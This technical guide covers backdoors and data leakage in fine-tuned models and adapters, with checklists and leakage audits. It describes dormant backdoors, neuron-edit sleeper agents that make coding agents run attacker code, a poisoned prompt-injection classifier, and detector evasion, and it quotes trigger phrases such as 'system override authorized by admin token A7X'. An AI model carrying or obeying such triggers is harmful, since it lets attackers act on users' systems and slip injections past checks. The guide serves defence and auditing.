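Some backdoors do nothing until the user adapts the model. *BadBone* (2026) describes one in image classifiers that activates only if the user has adapted the model by visual prompt learning and the image contains the attacker's trigger. Visual prompt learning keeps the model frozen and trains a pattern, much like a soft prompt, to add to every image.

Before adaptation, the trigger worked on 0.10% of images in one test, the same rate as for an untampered model. After adaptation, it worked close to 99% of the time on standard image tests, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed normal.

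The researchers tried six published defences on the poisoned models. Three were scanners, which had little to find because they examined the models before the backdoor was active. Neural Cleanse and ABS rated all six models as clean, while MNTD caught the larger models but missed most of the smaller ones. Of the three defences that try to repair a model, D-BR left the backdoor in place, and CLP suppressed it but damaged the model too badly for normal use.

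The attacker needs a good idea of the user's task, though not the user's data. In one case where the attacker used a poor substitute for that data, the trigger still worked, but the adapted model performed so badly on its intended task that the user would have noticed. The attack also requires the user to follow the publisher's advice on matching the model's original labels to the new ones.

BadBone has been shown only in image models, so its success rates can't be used to estimate how often a similar attack would work on text. A model that writes text also has no fixed set of labels to match up. The scanners failed because a test of the base model alone can't detect behaviour that depends on a later change. That limit carries over to language models, where soft prompts make a similar kind of change. BadBone provides no evidence about LoRA or full fine-tuning.

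Full fine-tuning can activate a hidden backdoor too, at least in image models. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes such an attack on image encoders, which turn pictures into lists of numbers. It also lists earlier attacks, including FAB (Finetuning-Activated Backdoor). According to the paper, backdoors built to survive fine-tuning often leave visible signs in the base model. Dormant ones avoid this because their makers suppress the behaviour before release.

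### Base models that capture the user's data

A dishonest publisher can also alter a base model so that, after a user fine-tunes it, it reveals the fine-tuning examples in answer to queries. A leakage test when the user downloads the model would find nothing, because the model has no private records to reveal before fine-tuning.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* reports that this attack was more effective on larger models. Under ideal conditions, it recovered nearly all the user queries in the training data. Neither simple detection methods nor adding noise during fine-tuning fully stopped it.

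Freezing the base model does not necessarily protect the data. *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) showed this for federated learning, in which several organisations, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their records. Each trains on its own data and sends only the weight changes to a central server, which combines them. The study considered a dishonest server that gives the participants a tampered adapter to train.

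Training normally mixes together the changes from different examples, which makes it hard to recover any one example. The tampered adapter keeps these changes separate, so the server can calculate the original text. Shi and colleagues reconstructed 59% to 79% of the training examples, with wording close in meaning to the originals. They used four models, from BERT to Llama 3.2 3B, and datasets that included news and medical questions. The adapted models performed as well as usual. The attack also got around secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the combined changes.

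The attack still worked when the participants trained with LoRA, including on models with 7 and 8 billion weights. But the attacker tampered with the adapter rather than the base model, and could see the combined weight changes. A company that creates its own adapter and keeps the trained weights private is not exposed to this attack, though it could still be exposed to one by a dishonest publisher who only needs to query the finished model.

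### Edited weights and coding agents

An inherited backdoor can do more damage in an agent, because the agent can act on a computer. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a November article from Microsoft's security researchers, warns that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Such an attack can be reliable even after clean training, as it was in Zhang's agents.

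Two days earlier, Microsoft had published a method called Lazarus, which plants a backdoor without any training. The attacker edits fewer than ten neurons, the units that make up a model's layers. In one demonstration, the backdoor was set to trigger when the year 2027 began, making the agent download and run the attacker's code during an ordinary task. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the method in a real attack.

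The attacker needs to be able to change the stored weights, but does not have to be the publisher. A compromised account or storage system would be enough, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). A company's own models are therefore at risk too, including a clean base model it downloaded months ago.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) says that advanced AI agents can spot such edits when asked to look. Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam told ITPro (*Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*) that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false alarm rates or costs. He also pointed out that catching experimental edits does not prove a scanner would catch an attacker trying to avoid it.

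### What a user can check

The team should download the model from the publisher's official account and record the exact version. If the model is a modified version of another, the team also needs to know who modified it and what data they used. A known publisher is less likely to have planted a backdoor, but may have unknowingly trained on poisoned web text.

**File hashes.** A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one weight produces a different code. The team can compare the hash of its download with the one the publisher lists, ideally in a separate place that an intruder could not also have changed. A match shows that the file is the one the publisher released, but not that it is safe. Microsoft is also working on cryptographic signatures to confirm that nobody has altered a model, according to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026),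 a report on the Russian technology site iXBT.

LoRA makes later checks easier because it freezes the base model's weights. The base model's hash at deployment should therefore match its hash at download. Full fine-tuning may change every weight for good reason, so the hash no longer helps and the team has to compare the weights themselves. Microsoft advises doing this before deployment and after every update, according to Help Net Security. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while planted neurons tend to show up as large changes in a few places. The comparison works only if the original model is clean.

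**Scanning.** A malware scan looks for harmful code in the model's files and will not find a backdoor that exists only in the weights. Scanners that test the model's behaviour have to find the trigger, which, as *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) points out, they can do only by guessing. A warning is a good reason to reject a model, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

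The team should run the held-out trigger test on both the base model and the finished model, with its adapter or soft prompt in place. If a phrase changes the answers only in the finished model, the likely explanations are that the team's own data contain poison or that adaptation activated a dormant backdoor. To help tell which, the team can adapt a base model from an unrelated publisher on the same data. If the phrase has the same effect in that model, the data are the more likely source.

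A team that finds an inherited backdoor should switch to another base model, since more training may not remove the backdoor. For agents, it also makes sense to limit the damage an undetected backdoor could do. Microsoft recommends giving an agent only the permissions it needs, running its code in an isolated environment and restricting its outgoing network traffic. A person should also approve high-impact actions, such as running commands or changing permissions.

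## Checking a downloaded adapter

A user who downloads a clean base model can still introduce a backdoor by adding someone else's adapter. People share adapters on public sites such as Hugging Face, usually as a file of weights plus a short configuration file that lists the base model's name and the adapter's rank. The user attaches the adapter to a copy of the base model and can later swap it for another or merge it into the base model's weights.

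*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hugging Face had more than 10,000 adapters in January 2024. By May 2026, public sites had hundreds of thousands, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026). A conference abstract from the software security organisation OWASP (2026) says that developers search for adapters, download them, merge them and ship the result, much as they would install a software package, and that almost nobody examines the weights.

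Inspecting the training data often doesn't help either. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) surveyed shared adapters and found that about 89% either came without their training data or were trained directly on public datasets. When a publisher names a public dataset, the user still has to trust the publisher that nothing was added to it.

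### Why a small file needs a full check

An adapter may be only 1% of the size of its base model, but it affects the calculation for every token. A speaker at the same OWASP conference described a backdoor that added 136 kilobytes of weights between two layers of an 8-billion-weight security model from Cisco. At 16 bits per weight, the model is more than 100,000 times as large as the backdoor. According to the abstract (OWASP, 2026), a digital signature proves who published a model but not what its weights do.

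The damage depends on what the finished system can do. In *LoRA backdoor threat*, an article from the software company Red Hat, Hepburn (2026) describes a pharmaceutical company whose assistant runs on a clean, well-tested base model, but a 35 MB adapter makes the assistant secretly send out data. Testing the base model alone would not reveal the problem.

### How many poisoned examples an adapter needs

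Lelle studied an adapter that labels prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are texts that try to make a model ignore its instructions. An attacker who knew of a backdoor in this classifier could get any injection past it.

The base model was Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and the clean training set had 546 examples. Lelle attached rank-16 LoRA to all the attention and feed-forward matrices, which added about 18 million trained weights, or 37 MB at 16 bits. To make each poisoned example, Lelle copied an injection from the training set, put "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of it and labelled it harmless. RFCs are numbered documents that describe internet standards, so the phrase looks like an ordinary technical reference.

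Lelle then put the trigger in front of 60 test injections and counted how many the classifier labelled harmless. The table shows the resulting attack success rate for the 1.5B model and a 7B model from the same family.

| Poisoned examples | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 26% |
| 10 | 2% | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |

On the 1.5B model, the backdoor was useless with 10 poisoned examples and fully reliable with 25. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95%. With 25 poisoned examples, the training set had 571 examples and training went through it between five and six times, so the model was trained on poisoned text about 140 times.

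The 7B model needed fewer poisoned examples, which is further evidence that larger models are not safer. However, its results varied widely when there were few poisoned examples. With five, the three runs gave success rates of 3%, 15% and 58%.

Results on the 1.5B model also varied in the middle of the range, and the average fell from 79% with 21 poisoned examples to 69% with 22. Lelle attributes this to which injections were copied. But each run's seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) also changed the adapter's starting weights and the order of the data, so the experiment cannot separate these causes.

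The attack's success also depended on rank. With 25 poisoned examples, it succeeded 53% of the time at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while clean accuracy hardly changed. This fits the pattern that Help Net Security reported for ProAttack and extends it to examples with wrong labels. The comparison between ranks is not quite fair, because Lelle used the same learning rate for all of them and kept α at 16, so the multiplier α/r fell from 2 at rank 8 to 0.5 at rank 32.

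Low rank can't protect someone who downloads an adapter, because the publisher chooses the rank. An attacker whose backdoor works only half the time at rank 8 can add more poisoned examples or train at rank 16.

### What the adapter learns as its trigger

To test for a backdoor, a user needs to know how close a guess must be to the real trigger. Lelle tried 42 phrases on the poisoned adapters. The 1.5B classifier trained on 50 poisoned examples let through 96% of injections after other RFC references with section numbers, but only 17% after similar references to other standards, such as "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1". The model had mostly learned to react to "RFC" rather than to technical references in general.

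Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the same kind of poisoned data, reacted instead to the opening "per" in the two runs where the backdoor worked well. The nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle had included as a harmless comparison, triggered the backdoor 85% to 90% of the time, probably because the model splits "perfunctory" into tokens that start with "per".

A second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", had a narrower effect on the 1.5B Qwen model. It worked 79% of the time on average with 25 poisoned examples. Close variations, such as replacing "authorized" with "approved", often worked too, but unrelated phrases had almost no effect. The same test phrases can therefore reveal one backdoor easily and miss another.

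### Testing behaviour

Lelle's first detector puts each of 21 phrases in front of the test injections and records how often the classifier labels them harmless. It then calculates two numbers:

- The mean is the average rate over all the phrases. It is high when many phrases set off the backdoor.
- The gap is the highest rate minus the mean. It is high when one phrase works much better than the others.

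For one adapter with 20 poisoned examples in its training data, the most effective phrase worked 53% of the time, 44 percentage points above the mean of 9%. For a clean adapter, the most effective phrase was 1.5 points above the mean.

To set a threshold, Lelle used four clean adapters and 30 trained with 15 to 24 poisoned examples. The gap and the mean each separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, even when the phrases included other RFC references but not the exact trigger. Without any RFC references, the AUC fell to 0.91 for the gap and 0.93 for the mean. In that case, at thresholds that raised no false alarms, the detector caught 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters with the gap and 26 with the mean.

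The second trigger was harder to detect. When Lelle removed every phrase related to it, the clean adapter had a gap of 2.9 points and the three poisoned ones had gaps of 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1, so the gap did not distinguish them from the clean one. The mean identified two of the three, and the third was right at the threshold.

That test also shows that a threshold based on four clean adapters is unreliable. Lelle had set the threshold for the gap at 2.5 points, but the new clean adapter had a gap of 3.1 with the full set of phrases, so the rule would have flagged it as poisoned.

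### Reading the weights

Lelle's second detector uses only the adapter's weights, without running the model. For each of the 196 matrices the adapter changes, it calculates the typical size of the change, measured as the square root of the average squared entry of BA. It then takes the standard deviation of these 196 sizes. A high result means the adapter changed some matrices much more than others. The calculation takes less than a second on an ordinary processor and doesn't require guessing anything about the trigger.

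The table gives the results in millionths:

| Base model | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 102.4 to 105.2 | 106.2 to 111.9 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.8 to 63.2 | 57.3 to 64.2 | 0.65 |

On the 1.5B model, every poisoned adapter scored above every clean one. Poisoning raised the average score by 4.6 millionths, about four times the clean adapters' standard deviation. On the 7B model, it raised the average by 0.5 millionths, a quarter of the clean adapters' standard deviation.

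Most of the variation in scores on the 7B model came from the random seed. All the adapters, clean or poisoned, scored between 57.3 and 60.0 when trained with one seed and between 62.3 and 64.2 when trained with another. So a clean adapter trained with the second seed looked more suspicious than any poisoned adapter trained with the first. Someone who downloads an adapter can't correct for this without knowing how the publisher's seed affected the score.

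Detection failed in the 7B group even when the backdoor was strong. With 15 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked 96% of the time, yet the average score was 61.3, the same as for clean adapters. The group also included some adapters with weak backdoors, which are harder to detect, but they do not explain this failure.

The behavioural detector also worked on the 7B and Llama models because it measures the wrong answers themselves. A clean adapter had a gap of about 1.5 points on both models, while a reliable backdoor produced a large gap if one of the phrases triggered it. With the threshold from the 1.5B model, the detector correctly classified one clean and six poisoned 7B adapters, and one clean and three poisoned Llama adapters.

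Other weight statistics worked on Llama, where four of the 19 that Lelle tried had an AUC of 1.00, but the test included only three clean and three poisoned adapters. A random number would separate two groups of that size perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten, so 19 random statistics would give about two perfect results on average.

Rank also changes the scores. The threshold set for rank 16 missed all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. A user can read the rank from the configuration file, but still needs clean adapters of the same rank to set a new threshold.

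These results come from one author's study of a narrow task with two possible answers, so the detector can count how often the label for an injection changes to "harmless". For an adapter that writes text, the user would have to decide which changes in the output count as suspicious. Lelle also trained the clean and poisoned adapters the same way, while adapters on a sharing site differ in their data, length of training and learning rate, all of which could affect the weight scores.

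### Detectors trained on many adapters

In PEFTGuard, Sun and colleagues used a trained neural network rather than a single chosen statistic to tell clean adapters from backdoored ones. The network's input is the full change an adapter makes to two attention matrices in every layer. They also released 13,300 adapters for training and testing such detectors.

PEFTGuard was 98% to 100% accurate on adapters for Llama 2 7B when it had trained on adapters with the same kind of backdoor. Weight-based detection can therefore work on a 7B model, even though Lelle's statistic failed on one. PEFTGuard had more information than that statistic, but it still reached 97% accuracy after training on only 100 adapters.

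The detector did much worse on unfamiliar backdoors. In most tests where it was trained on one type of trigger and tested on another, it was only 50% to 64% accurate, when guessing would give 50%. Training on three types and averaging several detectors raised accuracy on a fourth to between 90% and 95%. A detector trained on ordinary LoRA also scored 50% on AdaLoRA, a version that adjusts the rank during training. Base models with matrices of different sizes need a new detector.

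Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains a copy of the detector and adjusts the adapter to fool it. They conclude that evasion badly damages the adapter, but this was not always true. In one test, 65% of the altered adapters got past PEFTGuard. Their clean accuracy stayed at 97%, and their backdoors still worked 79% of the time on average.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, tested a simpler detector on three smaller models. It uses 20 numbers calculated from the attention matrices of a single layer, and it correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters for each model. However, they had to train a separate detector for each model, and they assumed that the attacker was not trying to evade it.

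Their most useful measures were of how far a few strong directions dominated the change, and the least useful was the change's overall size. Lelle found roughly the reverse. The two studies examined different matrices and planted different behaviour, so their disagreement suggests that users can't rely on one sign of a backdoor in every adapter.

*Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, describes a two-stage method for finding backdoored LoRA models before deployment. This is a vendor's account of its own work. Given the results above, a customer should ask which base models, ranks and triggers CrowdStrike tested, and how often the method flags clean adapters from real sharing sites.

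Another option is to search the model for the trigger. Microsoft's scanner first extracts text that the model has memorised, which may include poisoned examples. It then looks for phrases that cause unusual attention patterns and make the output much less random. The result is a ranked list of possible triggers. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), the scanner works best on backdoors that always produce the same output. A team could run it on the base model with the adapter attached, then try the listed phrases in its own trigger test.

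### What happens when adapters are merged

Merging an adapter into its base model keeps any backdoor and makes the adapter harder to inspect. Someone with the original base model can recover the adapter's changes by subtracting the original weights from the merged ones, but rounding may distort the small changes that a weight-based detector uses.

Users also combine adapters, for example one for medical language and one for answering politely. The simplest way is to take a weighted average of their changes to each matrix. If one adapter has a backdoor, averaging weakens the backdoor's effect but may not stop it.

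Suppose a trigger adds 6 points to the score for "harmless", while the rest of the prompt gives "injection" a 2-point lead. At half strength, the trigger adds 3 points, so the model still answers "harmless". At a quarter strength, it adds only 1.5 points, so the model answers "injection". Real models are less regular than this, so the user can't calculate a safe proportion in advance.

Sun and colleagues cite earlier research in which backdoors survived when an attacker combined poisoned adapters with clean ones, but they note that merging whole models often weakens a backdoor. Chen and colleagues describe attackers merging a poisoned adapter with a clean one to make a new adapter that looks useful. Each adapter in a merge and the resulting adapter therefore need separate checks.

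Mixing can also help repair a model. Sun and colleagues tested fine-mixing, which combines a backdoored model's weights with those of the original base model and trains the result on clean data. On film reviews, it cut attack success from 100% to 7.2%, close to the 4.6% for an unattacked model. Clean accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 96.1%. But this test used one known trigger. A user who finds a backdoor in an unmerged adapter can simply delete the adapter and return to the base model.

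### Malware in model files

Backdoors and malware need different checks. A backdoor in the weights changes the model's answers, while malware in a model's files attacks the computer that loads them, even if the model never answers a question.

Some model files use pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program opens the file. The security company Rapid7 found pickle-based model files on Hugging Face that installed remote access trojans, programs that let an attacker control the computer. The safetensors format avoids this risk because it stores numbers and descriptions rather than code, but it doesn't prevent backdoors, which consist only of numbers in the weights.

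Another route is the Python code that some publishers supply with a model. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs it if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined this practice across several sharing platforms.

In autumn 2026, an attacker used the setting to infect servers through fake copies of Qwen2 models. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. The most popular repository contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner disguised as a Linux system process. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

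That repository had 28,412 downloads by October 28, although each download may not have led to an infection. Hugging Face's automatic scanners missed the threat because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, not harmful behaviour in Python code. After the platforms removed the first accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days.

Turning off `trust_remote_code` is necessary but has not always been enough. In June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Hugging Face Transformers that let a malicious configuration file run code during an ordinary model load. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) reports that this worked even with the setting off. The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x (Tarre, *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*, 2026).

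### A checklist for accepting an adapter

The order matters because a team has to rule out malware before it can safely run the adapter to look for a backdoor.

1. Consider training an adapter instead. Lelle's classifier needed only 546 examples and 200 updates, and a team that trains its own adapter can inspect the data.
2. Check the publisher's exact account name, history and description of the training data. Don't treat a high download count as evidence of safety.
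3. Look at the list of files before loading anything. Accept weights only in safetensors format, and reject an adapter that needs its own Python code unless someone has reviewed that code.
4. Update Transformers to a version later than 5.2.x and keep `trust_remote_code` off. Load the adapter for the first time on an isolated machine with no passwords, private data or internet access.
5. Record the hashes of the adapter and the base model. Check that the configuration file gives the expected base model, rank and matrices.
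6. Measure accuracy on ordinary inputs, with and without the adapter, to see whether it is useful.
7. Run a trigger test with varied phrases, including technical references, claims of authority, common opening words and nonsense. Run the same test on several clean adapters for the same job, if possible, to see how much the results normally vary.
8. Use a weight detector only if its makers have tested it on the same base model and type of adapter. Investigate any warning, but don't accept an adapter just because the detector finds nothing.
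9. Keep the accepted adapter as a separate file so that it is easy to remove. If the job requires merging it, repeat the accuracy and trigger tests on the merged model.
10. Give the finished system only the permissions it needs, and repeat the checks whenever the publisher releases a new version.

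## How to measure whether training data leaks

The checks so far test for planted behaviour, but private records can also leak from a model that nobody has tampered with. A team can measure this leakage by attacking its own model before release. The team knows which records it used for training, so it can count how often the attack is right.

Suppose a clinic has 20,000 patient letters and wants to fine-tune a model on some of them. An audit has five steps:

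1. Set aside a random half of the letters before training, to serve as non-members.
2. Decide what an attacker could see, such as token probabilities or only text.
3. Train the model on the other half, then give all 20,000 letters a membership score.
4. Fix a false positive rate, such as 1%, and find the threshold that gives it.
5. Report the share of members above the threshold, with its uncertainty.

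### Choosing the non-members

The split has to be random so that the two groups differ only in whether the model trained on them. The clinic should also remove duplicate letters first and split by patient. Otherwise a "non-member" letter may repeat most of a letter in the training data. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) points out that such overlap makes the distinction between members and non-members less clear.

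A clinic that forgot to set letters aside might use newer ones, but this can ruin the audit. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined WikiMIA, a test set whose members are Wikipedia pages from before 2017 and whose non-members date from 2023 or later. The best published attack found 43.2% of members at a 5% false positive rate. A classifier that only counted words, and never queried a language model, found 94.7%. Similar blind tests beat the published attacks on all eight datasets the researchers tried.

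Even a one-month gap can matter. Research papers posted in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a label used by one conference. A new drug or a new doctor's name could have the same effect at the clinic.

The clinic can test its own split of members and non-members with a word-counting classifier, whose AUC should be close to 0.5. A much higher value would mean that an attack could succeed without any leakage from the model. In *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025) drew members and non-members from the same datasets and got AUCs between 0.485 and 0.536.

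### What the attacker can see

The clinic should assume the most detailed access that a real attacker could get. If it publishes the model or its adapter, anyone can run it and calculate the probability of every token. An attacker gains little more by reading the weights directly, according to research cited in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026).

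Hiding a model's token probabilities makes an attack harder, but the effect varies between datasets. Lu and colleagues' attack puts a masked or reworded copy of a record in the prompt and measures how much this helps the model predict the original. The copy helps less if the record was in the training data, because the model has already learned it. When the attack used only text instead of token probabilities, its AUC fell from 0.942 to 0.914 on one set of medical conversations and from 0.959 to 0.781 on a set of medical instructions.

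Text-only attacks can also work on commercial models. Niu, Ge and Huang report in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) that they identified an average of 42.0% of members at a 5% false positive rate on three commercial models, including GPT-5-Chat. Outsiders can't randomly assign which texts go into a commercial model's training data, so results like this also need the word-counting check.

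### Scores based on the loss

The two simplest scores are the loss itself and its fall between the base model and the fine-tuned model. These invented figures show how they can disagree:

| Letter | Loss before fine-tuning | Loss after fine-tuning | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard appointment letter, not in training | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Unusual case history, in training | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

By loss alone, the appointment letter looks more like a member, but the case history's loss fell much further.

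The base model is an imperfect reference because fine-tuning also teaches the clinic's general style, which lowers the loss on letters outside the training data. A reference model trained on similar letters would also have learned that style, so the remaining difference in loss would better reflect what the fine-tuned model learned from the individual letter.

### Attacks that train a reference model

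Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) trains many reference models, some with a given record and some without it, then checks which group the audited model resembles more. Jebreel and Sánchez used 256 reference models in their tests. Training that many large language models would be very expensive.

RMIA, or the robust membership inference attack, needs far fewer. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, designed it to work with as few as one reference model. It compares the record x with many other records z from the same population:

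score(x) = share of records z for which [p(x)/q(x)] ÷ [p(z)/q(z)] ≥ γ

Here p is the probability under the audited model, q is the average probability under the reference models, and γ, which is at least 1, sets the margin x needs in the comparison.

Suppose the audited model gives the correct answer for x a probability of 0.6, and the reference models give it 0.2 on average. The ratio for x is 3. If five other records have ratios of 1, 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 4, then x has a higher ratio than four of the five and scores 0.8 with γ = 1. A non-member is equally likely to fall anywhere in this ranking, so flagging only scores of at least 0.99 gives a false positive rate of about 1%. This threshold requires at least 100 comparison records. In the version of the attack that needs less computation, none of the reference models has trained on x, so the attack adjusts q upwards to compensate.

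With one reference model, RMIA's AUC on an image dataset was at least 25% higher than LiRA's. Zarifzadeh and colleagues report that RMIA outperforms LiRA with any number of reference models, while Jebreel and Sánchez cite evidence that LiRA is at least as good with more than 128. A team auditing a language model will rarely train that many, so RMIA is the more practical choice, although neither paper tested the attacks on language models.

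The reference data matter as much as the formula. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a reference attack became much weaker when its reference data were less similar to the training data. Their method, SPV-MIA, prompts the fine-tuned model to generate text and trains the reference model on that text. It would be easier for the clinic to set aside a third random group of letters for the reference model.

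### The Error Zone score

All of these scores reduce a record to one overall probability. In January 2026, Ilić and colleagues proposed looking only at the tokens that the fine-tuned model gets wrong, meaning that its most probable token is not the actual one. For each of these tokens, they calculate the change in log-probability:

δ = log(probability after fine-tuning) − log(probability under the base model)

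The Error Zone score is EZ = P/N, where P is the sum of all the increases and N is the sum of all the decreases, counted as positive numbers.

Here is an invented example with five tokens from the middle of a letter:

| Actual token | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Top prediction | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reports | 0.10 | 0.20 | Wrong | +0.69 |
| severe | 0.05 | 0.025 | Wrong | −0.69 |
| left | 0.02 | 0.06 | Wrong | +1.10 |
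| knee | 0.20 | 0.30 | Wrong | +0.41 |
| pain | 0.80 | 0.88 | Right | Not counted |

P is 0.69 + 1.10 + 0.41 = 2.20 and N is 0.69, so EZ is about 3.2. A score of 1 would mean that the increases and decreases balanced.

Ilić and colleagues derive the score by splitting each change into two parts, δ = M + G, where M is the direct effect of training on this record and G is the effect of training on all the others. M is zero for a non-member. For a member, they assume M is never negative, because training on a token pushes its probability up. If G is positive, adding M makes P larger. If G is negative, adding M makes N smaller or turns the decrease into an increase. Training on the record can therefore only raise P/N or leave it unchanged.

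Dividing P by N also puts records on the same scale. If every change in the example were ten times as large, P − N would be too, but EZ would still be 3.2. A record full of unpredictable words therefore doesn't get a high score just because its probabilities move a lot.

### Why the wrong tokens carry the signal

This happens because, as with the labels in poisoned data, the gradient raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. In the example, 1 − p is 0.20 for "pain" and 0.98 for "left". A given rise in the score also raises the log-probability in proportion to 1 − p. The combined effect is therefore proportional to (1 − p)², which is about 0.20² = 0.04 for "pain" and 0.98² = 0.96 for "left", or 24 times as large.

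The model isn't trained directly on a non-member, so the probabilities it assigns to that record's tokens change only because of what it learned from other records, and they can rise or fall. After full fine-tuning of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, the correct token moved up the model's ranking at 69% of the positions the model got wrong in members and 52% in non-members. At positions the model got right, the figures were 32% and 28%.

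The choice of tokens matters more than the exact formula. In a test on a larger GPT-2 model, the P/N score had an AUC of 0.895 on wrong tokens and 0.797 on right ones. The share of wrong tokens whose probability rose worked slightly better, with an AUC of 0.904.

*JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) found a similar pattern in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Focusing on tokens that the model was unsure of before fine-tuning helped raise the average AUC on one model from 0.819 to 0.902. Without the model from before fine-tuning for comparison, the average AUC was 0.609.

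The table shows how much the choice of score can matter. Ilić and colleagues fully fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 passages of news and tested four attacks:

| Attack | AUC | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.742 | 5.5% |
| Loss compared with the base model | 0.961 | 14.7% |
| SPV-MIA, which trains a reference model | 0.927 | 31.4% |
| Error Zone score | 0.993 | 82.6% |

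The Error Zone score needs only one pass through each of the two models, but it has weaknesses. It ignores any token that training has made the model's top prediction, even though that token may be strongly memorised. If the model gets every token right, there is nothing to score, and Ilić and colleagues suggest treating the record as a member. In one test, the false positives averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members, so the clinic should check short letters separately.

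### What the result means in use

The news test had 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. Finding 82.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate means 8,260 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, so almost 99% of the flags are right. That share falls when most candidates are non-members, as in the earlier example of 100 members among 10,000 names. If m is the share of candidates who are members, the share of flags that are right is

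m × TPR ÷ [m × TPR + (1 − m) × FPR]

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The same attack found 33.1% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, which gives these results:

| Members among the candidates | Flags that are right at 1% false positives | Flags that are right at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 90.2% | 97.4% |
| 1% | 45.5% | 77.0% |

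If only 1% of the candidates are members of the training set, fewer than half of those flagged at the looser threshold are actually members. The stricter threshold finds fewer members, but each flag is more likely to be correct.

An attacker also has to guess where to put the threshold, while the clinic can set it using known non-members. Jebreel and Sánchez tested thresholds taken from the attacker's own models on image classifiers. They aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001%, but in one test the actual rate averaged 0.033%. When 1% of the records were members, an average of 67% of those flagged as members were flagged correctly, whereas a threshold fitted to the audited model had produced no false positives. The clinic's result is therefore closer to the worst-case leakage from the attack it used.

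The clinic can estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, as Ilić and colleagues did. This means drawing letters at random from the scored set, with repeats, and recalculating the result, 1,000 times over. The clinic then reports the range that contains the middle 95% of these results. For 8,260 out of 10,000 members and a fixed threshold, that range would be about 81.9% to 83.3%.

The threshold is also uncertain, especially at low false positive rates. With 10,000 non-members, the threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate depends on the ten highest-scoring ones. With 500, a single false positive is already a rate of 0.2%, so the clinic could not measure a rate of 0.1%.

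Bootstrapping doesn't show how much the result would change if the clinic trained the model again. In one of Jebreel and Sánchez's tests, LiRA found 2.7% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate and 0.25% at a 0.001% rate, with standard deviations across models of 0.7 and 0.20 points. If the clinic can train the model only once, it should say so in its report.

### Canaries and exposure

Another way to measure leakage is to plant an artificial secret, called a canary, in the training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, used the sentence "The random number is 281265017". There are a billion possible nine-digit endings, and the test ranks all of them by how probable the trained model finds them. The exposure is

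exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

The planted number ranked first, so its exposure was log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 29.9. A rank of 1,000 would have given about 19.9. Exposure rises by one point each time the rank halves.

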